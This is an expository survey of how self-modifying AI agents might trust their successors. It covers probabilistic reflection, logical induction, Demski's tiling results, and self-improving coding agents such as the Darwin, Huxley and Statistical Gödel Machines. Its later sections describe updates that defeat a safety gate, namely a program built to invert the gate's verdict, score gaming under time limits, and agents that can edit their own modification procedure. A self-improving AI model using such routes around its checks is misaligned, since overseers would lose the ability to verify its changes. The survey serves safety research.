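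The last check relies on Lean's logic, but that logic need not be fully sound. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, so a Lean proof of it guarantees its truth if the logic is consistent. The twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is Π2. For a Lean proof of it to guarantee its truth, the logic must also be 1-consistent.

Checking each output is also the remedy for Weaver's naturalistic trust, where an assistant reports that it has proved something and the machine has to fetch the proof. It works well in mathematics because people can wait to use a theorem until someone has checked it. At the dam, A could check B's proof before every gate movement, but A would have to stay in place with its checker unchanged, and the checker would have to be fast enough to keep up with B.

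Breitner faced the same choice when designing a checker. His first attempt, before con-leche, justified every step of every proof separately in a simple version of set theory, so nobody would have had to trust the checker as a whole. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche instead relies on a single proof, made in advance, that covers every proof it will ever accept, and it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

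## Probabilistic trust in one's future beliefs

The agents described so far need a proof before they hand over control, but an agent that assigns probabilities could do so without one. At the dam, A might hand over the gates because it considers B's decisions very likely to be safe. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that he did not use this to show that an agent could approve its successors. A probabilistic agent still needs consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, and those beliefs have to justify the handover.

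### A language that contains its own probabilities

By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate. The draft *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, showed that such a language can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, including sentences that mention P. MIRI announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

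They require the probabilities to be coherent. This means that one can distribute a total weight of 1 over the possible interpretations of a base theory T so that P(φ) is the weight of those in which φ is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0. The reasoner must also know its own probabilities, in the sense of this reflection schema for all rational numbers a and b:

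If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. The condition is about the actual probability of φ, while the conclusion is about the reasoner's belief about that probability, which it expresses with the symbol P.

In the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky tests the schema on G, a variant of the liar sentence that reads "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If P(G) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of this, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3.

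The reasoner cannot know this exact value, because then it would be certain that G is false. It is certain only that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.3. It assigns a 30% chance to the value being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being 0.3 or slightly above.

To prove that suitable probabilities exist, Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem:

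1. Consider all coherent ways of assigning probabilities that make T certain. They form a compact convex set, which roughly means that mixtures and limits of its members are also members.
2. For each assignment P, list all the true statements of the form "the probability of φ is strictly between a and b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments that are certain of everything on this list.
3. f(P) is never empty, because one can take an interpretation of T, let the symbol P stand for the actual assignment P, and give this interpretation all the weight. f(P) is also convex, since a mixture of two assignments that are certain of the list is certain of it too.
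4. If P changes gradually towards a limit, any strict inequality that holds at the limit already holds shortly before it. The sets f(P) therefore fit together continuously enough for Kakutani's theorem.
5. By the theorem, some P belongs to f(P), so it is certain of every statement on its own list.

Step 4 would fail for inequalities that allow equality, because a probability can approach 0.3 from above, making "at most 0.3" true at the limit but false at every point before it.

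### What the strict inequalities cost

The reasoner can state its probabilities with any desired accuracy, but never exactly. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one of the draft's authors calls this a modest limitation and notes that programmers, similarly, do not rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

The drawback is more serious than this suggests. In an interpretation that contained only the ordinary numbers, a probability within every positive distance of 0.3 would be exactly 0.3, so G would be false. The 30% of the weight that makes G true must therefore go to non-standard interpretations, in which some numbers are larger than every ordinary number and some differences are correspondingly small. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that a coherent, reflective P in fact gives all its weight to such interpretations, so the reasoner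 is certain that the numbers are not just the ordinary ones.

The proof also gives no method for calculating P. Another commenter points out that, in the draft, T's axiom schemas do not apply to formulas containing the symbol P. If T is PA, for example, the reasoner cannot use induction on statements about its own probabilities.

The schema is also too weak to guarantee sensible decisions. One commenter considers a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.1", so that P(G) is 0.1. A risky option pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while a safe option pays $5. The risky option is worth $9 on average. But under some coherent P that satisfies the reflection schema, the agent is certain to choose the safe option and expects G to be true if it takes the risky one. The schema allows this because it does not constrain what the agent expects after an action to which it gives probability 0.

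### The button again

Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent using this system may wait forever to press the button. The proof is short in a simple case. Let Fₙ be the sentence "someone presses the button after step n". At each step n, the agent waits if P(Fₙ) = 1 and presses the button otherwise. T describes this rule.

1. Suppose P(Fₙ) is below 1 for some n. Since Fₙ₊₁ implies Fₙ, P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 1 too.
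2. By the reflection schema, the agent is certain that P(Fₙ₊₁) is below 1.
3. It is therefore certain that the agent at step n + 1 will press the button. But then P(Fₙ) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So P(Fₙ) = 1 for every n, and nobody ever presses the button.

The agent is wrongly certain that someone will press the button. Lowering the threshold from certainty to 99% does not help because, by the same argument, P(Fₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. The proof does not use Löb's theorem, so avoiding that theorem does not prevent the paradox. The agent's beliefs can be coherent because, in the non-standard interpretations, someone may press the button at a step that comes after every ordinary step.

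*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in a system derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of programs that can consult the oracle. It can consistently predict both that the button will eventually be pressed and that no particular agent will press it.

### Logical induction

Christiano's reasoner has one fixed set of probabilities that nobody knows how to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method that revises its probabilities as it runs. It can assign a probability below 1 to a sentence that it will later prove. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from facts about arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be certain of it without doing the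 calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and Pₙ(φ) is its price on day n. A separate process slowly lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies that a program can generate in polynomial time, meaning reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits the market.

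Suppose the market priced $1 shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. If no fast method can predict these digits, about a tenth of the shares pay out, so a trader could profit without limit by selling them. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents.

To construct an inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues cap each trader's losses and combine more and more traders into a single one. Every day, the algorithm finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change. No trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 30 cents, so the market can also price the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 30 cents". With one such sentence for each day, the price approaches 30 cents over time.

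### The self-trust theorem

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later prices. Let φₙ be a sentence that a fast program can write down on day n, let f(n) be a later day, and let p be a probability. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Let H be 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most p and 1 if it exceeds p by at least a small margin δ, with a gradual rise in between. The theorem is

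Eₙ[1(φₙ) · H] ≳ p · Eₙ[H]

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. Ignoring the margin, and assuming that a high later price is not too unlikely, this amounts to

Pₙ(φₙ, given that P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

Suppose φₙ is the statement that a certain gate movement at the dam is safe. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that its later price for φₙ will exceed 0.9, it should assign a probability of at least about 45% to the combined outcome that the price exceeds 0.9 and the movement is safe. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying underpriced shares in the combined outcome today and selling shares in φₙ whenever the later price exceeds 0.9.

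This differs from the similar-looking step from "my successor proves φ" to φ, which Löb's theorem blocks. The difference is clearest when φₙ is 0 = 1. The left side is then zero, so A must consider it very unlikely that its price for 0 = 1 will exceed p on day f(n). One can check this by calculating that day's prices, whereas to prove a successor's theory sound, A would have to rule out proofs of 0 = 1 of any length.

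Garrabrant and colleagues similarly prove that, for any computable function f, a logical inductor for PA becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction in PA has f(n) or fewer symbols. But the probability it assigns to the full consistency of PA converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency. The exact value depends on how the designers built the inductor, so A could not treat it as an objective measure of how safe it is to trust PA.

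Unlike soundness, which covers every theorem of a theory at once, self-trust covers one sequence of sentences at a time and holds only in the limit. A therefore cannot use the theorem to calculate the risk of handing over the gates on a particular day. The theorem also concerns A's own later prices, so it does not cover a successor B that forms its beliefs differently. Garrabrant and colleagues call the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Among its drawbacks, they list that it has poor bounds on convergence, uses resources inefficiently and does not make decisions.

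The criterion does not clearly protect the agent with the button either. If nobody ever presses it, the inductor learns not to expect a press before any computable deadline. But unless the theory proves that nobody will press the button, a trader that bets against an eventual press never collects, and its possible losses keep growing. The price of "someone will press the button eventually" can therefore stay high.

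### Attempts to build an agent on it

In June 2018, the forum user Diffractor analysed an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions each day. The agent eventually trusts its own choices at least as much as those of any other fast procedure, but only for a fixed number of days ahead and only if the other procedure does not depend on the agent's prices. The proof requires the other procedure's actions to be written out explicitly, which A cannot do for a successor whose decisions it cannot predict.

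This trust is hard to extend over longer periods because small doubts add up. Diffractor compares this to swimming to a distant island that keeps receding. A swimmer may believe that anyone who keeps going will get there, yet stay on land for fear of giving up along the way. The analysis lists nine obstacles in all. For example, an agent that never rewrites its code gets no evidence about what a rewrite would do, and an agent may misjudge its later self's opinions if that later self has forgotten something.

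Two months later, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Diffractor tried an agent that chooses both an action and the program that will act next. The aim was to show that an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose another such agent as its successor. The argument has four assumptions:

- The agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular option it will choose.
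- The environment is fair, so it rewards or punishes what the agent does and not how the agent decides.
- The later agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and can therefore copy it.
- Given certain facts about its next choice, the agent trusts its later self's estimates.

If a rival program would make a better move, a later maximizer can copy that move and remain a maximizer. The later agent therefore sees no advantage in the rival, and by the last assumption, neither does the present agent. Diffractor shows why copying is needed with the example of an environment that rewards a certain dance. An agent that half remembers the steps might do better by turning itself into a program that knows them, unless it can find out what that program would do and imitate it.

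The proof requires exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies them only in the limit. The proof fails if the later agent explores, meaning that it sometimes tries actions that look worse. But if the agent never explores, its estimates for actions it never takes may become meaningless. A commenter objected that the last assumption fails for undecidable sentences. Diffractor replied that it needs to hold only for facts that the agent learns by the next day, but later became less confident of it. Diffractor also did not know how the agent would behave in the procrastination paradox.

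### Demski's case for probabilistic results

Abram Demski has said in forum discussions that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious. He also thinks expected value describes agents better than a search for proofs does. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, and show that they persist, than have the agent prove every action safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

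Demski and colleagues define trust differently: one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. Their 2025 theorems are about updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once in a fair environment gains nothing by modifying itself, but it also never has to trust a later decision, because it has already made all of them.

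A version of the agent that chooses each action separately has to trust its later choices, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a green or a red button on two occasions, and gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now, so it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems do not arise.

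Their main theorem considers a modification that forces a particular action in one later situation. The agent compares it with leaving its later self free:

1. By a fairness assumption, the modification is worth the same as only pretending to make it and then taking the forced action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a present action, other than a self-modification, and a later action.
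3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later self takes its part in the best combination, even though the agent does not know which action that is.
4. By the coordination assumption, the later self's own best choice is its part in the best combination.
5. The agent knows that its later self will make its own best choice, so it can do at least as well without the modification.

Unlike agents that must prove a successor's theory sound, this agent needs no guarantee that its later beliefs are true. But the argument depends on step 3, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They concede that this almost violates the requirement that an agent trust its successor without predicting it. The theorem also shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent could still modify itself if it considers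 both options equally good, and a badly mistaken agent might see no reason to change.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the strong assumptions with logical induction, but an inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary. An updateless agent that relied on them would keep making commitments based on beliefs formed before it had time to think. The inductor also can't assign probabilities to sentences that fully describe the possible belief states, because those states are too large. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor to address this second problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions will lead to a satisfactory theorem.

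*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, weakens step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, and the other steps hold exactly, a modification can look better by at most ε. The paper then shows that a learning agent's average error approaches zero under further conditions. One option is to assume that the agent's actions in the two situations are independent. Another is to require the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, but ever more rarely. The agent can learn what a modification would do by taking the forced action without rewriting itself, which avoids the risk of an irreversible change.

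An average that approaches zero still allows infinitely many serious errors, and a single one at the dam could cause a flood. If the agent made a serious error on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 in the first million rounds, a rate of 0.1%, and the rate would keep falling.

The follow-up also assumes that each modification determines a single later action and that the same inductor stays in charge. If A instead hands control to a program B with its own inductor, there are two sets of prices, and the follow-up leaves open how A should value B's decisions. It suggests drawing on Demski's September 2025 manuscript *Communication & Trust*. A would then tell B which questions matter for its decisions and what standards its beliefs about them should meet, without having to predict what B will do.

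## Tests and statistical bounds in place of proofs

Program A could also test B on simulated floods, compare the results with its own, and give B control of the gates if B does better. Recent self-improving systems similarly try out a rewrite and measure the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

### Coding agents that edit their own code

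Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start from a single coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code that determines its tools and working methods. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
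2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because a change that does not help immediately may lead to a useful one later. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems in Python, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each agent could build only on the most recent version.

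The highest of many test scores tends to overstate the ability of the agent that earned it. Suppose 80 agents can each solve 20% of all tasks, and each takes a separate test of 200 tasks. The highest score will be about 27% by luck alone. Luck could explain many of the smaller gains in a rise from 20% to 50%, but not the whole rise.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent that codes better is often no better at improving itself, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues assume. For example, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks might have descendants that average 35%, while one that solves 30% might have descendants that average 50%. Their machine therefore rates an agent by its descendants' scores. It estimates this rating from partial test results and uses it to decide which agents to develop further.

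Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this measure could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The Gödel machine also accounts for the later rewrites that a switch leads to. But a real system can test only the descendants that already exist, so it has the least evidence about a new agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on both benchmarks and used less computing time. Its best agent, developed with GPT-5 mini and then run with GPT-5, matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. Wang and colleagues also report that their agent beat SWE-agent, a leading open-source agent designed by people, when both used GPT-5 mini.

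### A certificate for each update

Neither machine limits the chance of adopting a change that looked good only by luck. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds such a limit in a Statistical Gödel Machine. The machine runs the current and proposed versions under the same random conditions and records the difference in performance, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive difference means the proposed version did better. The machine adopts the proposal only if the differences are strong enough evidence that their true average is above zero.

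One certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent comparisons have an average difference d, and the machine accepts a risk α of being wrong, it adopts the proposal only if

d − 2·√(ln(1/α) / 2n) > 0

With 100 comparisons and a risk of 5%, the average difference must exceed about 0.24.

Another certificate works like a series of bets and lets the machine stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λX after each comparison, where X is the difference and λ is a fraction fixed in advance. If the true average of X is zero or less, the stake cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the machine adopts the proposal when the stake reaches that level.

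Suppose λ is 0.2 and each comparison is a clear win (+1) or a clear loss (−1) for the proposal. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the proposal wins 62.5% of the time, the true average is 0.25, and the stake typically grows by about 3% per comparison. At a risk of 2.5%, the stake has to reach 40, which takes about 120 comparisons.

### An error budget for all updates

A small risk at each test adds up over many tests. If A allowed a 5% risk each time and tested 20 useless updates independently, it could have a 64% chance of adopting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total budget δ for the whole series and give the kth full test a risk of

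δ / (k(k + 1))

The sum of these amounts stays below δ, however many tests there are. With a budget of 5% and the bets described above, the first tests use most of it:

| Test | Risk allowed | Total risk so far | Stake needed | Typical number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 120 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | 240 | 180 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 2,200 | 250 |
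| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 202,000 | 400 |

The chance that the machine ever adopts an update that is not an improvement is therefore at most 5%. The tests need not be independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. This bound applies from the first update, whereas the self-trust of a logical inductor holds only in the limit.

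The bound holds only if the machine fixes the proposal, the current version and the allowed risk before it collects the test data. The machine can reuse a pool of test items if it draws a new random sample each time, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

The 2025 version of the method also broke the bound by carrying the stake over from one proposal to the next, even after adopting an update. A good update could therefore leave the stake so high that a harmful update passed the next test. A later revision resets the stake to 1 before each test.

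### What the experiments support

The revision also corrects several results. On CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark, the 2025 version reported that the machine had adopted one of ten proposals, for a gain of 5.51 percentage points over 30 paired training runs. But because a difference in accuracy can lie anywhere between −100 and 100 points, Hoeffding's inequality with 30 pairs and a risk of 10% requires an average gain of about 39 points to certify an improvement. The revision gives the gain as 1.538 points. It also no longer counts two other updates as certified, one on the simpler benchmark CIFAR-10 and one on a simulated lunar lander.

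The rejected proposals show more clearly why a second test is useful. On ImageNet-100, another image benchmark, one proposal looked 2.9 points better after four short training runs but was 4 points worse after twelve longer ones. In a numerical integration task, machines that used only a quick first test adopted a harmful update in 76.5% of runs, while those that also required a full test never did.

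Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals. The tests accepted at least one update that was no improvement in 3.95% of the series when each test had its own 5% error allowance, and in 0.15% when all the tests shared a 5% error budget. The shared budget reduced the number of good updates per series from 5.4 to 5.0 when the best proposals brought a gain of 0.25, and from 1.3 to 0.3 when they brought a gain of 0.10. A better statistical method would help only a little with gains as small as 0.10. In the tenth full test, the betting method would accept a proposal with that gain about 5% of the time, and no method limited to 512 comparisons could accept it more than 15% of the time.

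### Updates that defeat the gate

These error rates come from limited data, but a gate can fail even if it has every update's complete code. Moser and colleagues proved that no gate that always halts can accept every improvement and reject everything else. In their proof, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent outputs 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is an update q that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate always halts, so q does too, and the gate either accepts an update that is no better than the current agent or rejects an improvement. The gate also fails if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, because the behaviour of a program on the list can depend on which one the gate picks. Letting the gate flip coins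 does not help if its chance of error must be at most one third on every update, because one could then calculate its exact chance of accepting each update and use that to build a perfect gate without coins.

Either half of the guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one. A gate that requires a proof of improvement is also safe if its proof system is sound, and it accepts some updates, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

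The theorem requires a gate that works for every possible program, however long it runs. It does not imply that harmful updates will often get past the gates of real systems. A designer whose system proposes only small changes to a few settings may never meet an update like q. The danger is greater if the system can learn to predict the gate's decisions.

The full guarantee holds again if the gate measures only what a program does within T steps and evaluates a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and select one that scores higher than the current agent. An update like q no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

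But the guarantee now covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise this score while making the program worse. Suppose a program can solve all ten tasks in a test, but none within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one more task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the tasks. The updates do not refer to the gate or involve any attempt to deceive it. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

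### Finite risk and unlimited acceptance

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep accepting changes forever at a finite total risk. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

- The sum δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
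- The sum t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

The second condition counts safe changes, whether or not they improve anything.

The main theorem is about gates that classify proposals by certain measured features. It assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that any set of features that safe proposals sometimes have also occurs among unsafe ones, and not too much more rarely. Hölder's inequality then gives

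tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. A gate that becomes stricter with unsafe proposals must therefore become stricter with safe ones too. If δₙ is 1/n² and β is 2/3, for example, tₙ can be at most C/n^(4/3), and these numbers have a finite sum. The theorem says that the two conditions are incompatible whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, provided the overlap is strong enough for that p.

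Both conditions can hold if the risk δₙ falls more slowly, for example like 1/(n·(ln n)²), but progress is still slow. Scrivens calculates the best possible result when the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the risks δₙ add up to 1, the gate can accept at most about 9 out of 100 proposals, or about 87 out of a million, even if all of them are safe.

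Scrivens concludes that gates should verify proposals instead of classifying them. The example is a controller already proved safe with a margin m. If changing its settings by a distance r can shift its behaviour by at most L·r, every controller within m/L of it is also safe. A gate that accepts only these controllers has no risk, so it uses none of the budget.

The theorem does not apply to this gate because no controllers within that distance are unsafe, so the assumption of overlap fails. The gate can accept infinitely many proposals, but all of them stay within this fixed distance of the original controller. The gate needs information that separates safe from unsafe changes, and a proof is one way to get it. In a test on the language model GPT-2, all 50 changes sampled within the distance were safe. However, Scrivens had estimated L from samples, so the result did not prove that there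 was no risk.

More data can also separate safe changes from unsafe ones. Wu and colleagues prove that their machine will almost certainly stop adopting updates eventually if every test is capped at the same number of win-or-loss comparisons. But in the table above, the hundredth test needs only about three times as many comparisons as the first. If the tests can grow this slowly and proposals with a gain of at least 0.25 keep coming, a machine can adopt updates forever within a 5% budget.

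### Learners that outgrow their data

On a fixed task, gains of that size cannot continue indefinitely, because no program can do better than a perfect score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a limit of this kind for agents that learn from examples. If every update must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point, an agent that starts at 30% and cannot go below 10% can make at most 20 updates. Smaller gains allow more updates but take more data to detect. With the certificates above, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many comparisons.

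Wang, Dorchen and Jin's main theorem is about agents that change what they can learn. Suppose an agent uses a polynomial to separate safe water levels from unsafe ones, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that fits its data better. With a high enough degree, it can fit any labels on any finite set of different levels, even random labels, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it will be right about new levels. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the available rules can label in every possible way. The theorem is that some finite number of examples is enough for reliable learning, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the set of all rules the agent could ever reach has finite VC dimension.

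Under one proposal, an agent accepts an update only if the error on separate validation data falls by a set margin and the new rules belong to a family whose VC dimension is below a fixed limit. With high probability, every accepted update then reduces the true error rate.

The proof assumes that all the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. At the dam, a change in the climate or in how B operates the gates could violate this assumption. The theorem is also about the worst possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well where such theorems give no guarantee. It therefore shows only that no guarantee of this kind covers a flexible agent, not that the agent will fail.

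### Testing and Löb's theorem

None of these limits comes from Löb's theorem. A cannot prove in general that an exact copy of itself is reliable, but it can run the copy on 1,000 simulated floods and see that it does well. A stronger theory lets A prove more about such a successor, and more data makes a statistical test more accurate, but neither lets A correctly accept or reject every program.

A can learn from a test only what the test measures. If B handles all 1,000 simulated floods safely, A can be 95% confident that B fails in fewer than 0.3% of floods like these. That still allows almost 3,000 failures in a million such floods. The result also does not cover kinds of flood that the simulation leaves out. A proof could show that the water stays below the crest at every time step, but it too would depend on an accurate model of the dam.

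The guarantees also depend on a gate that the agent cannot change. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the procedure that selects parents and maintains its archive. Wang, Dorchen and Jin require the agent either to leave the two checks alone or to preserve the limit on flexibility whenever it changes them. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A designer could test a new gate before installing it, but would have to judge the result by the old gate or some other fixed standard.
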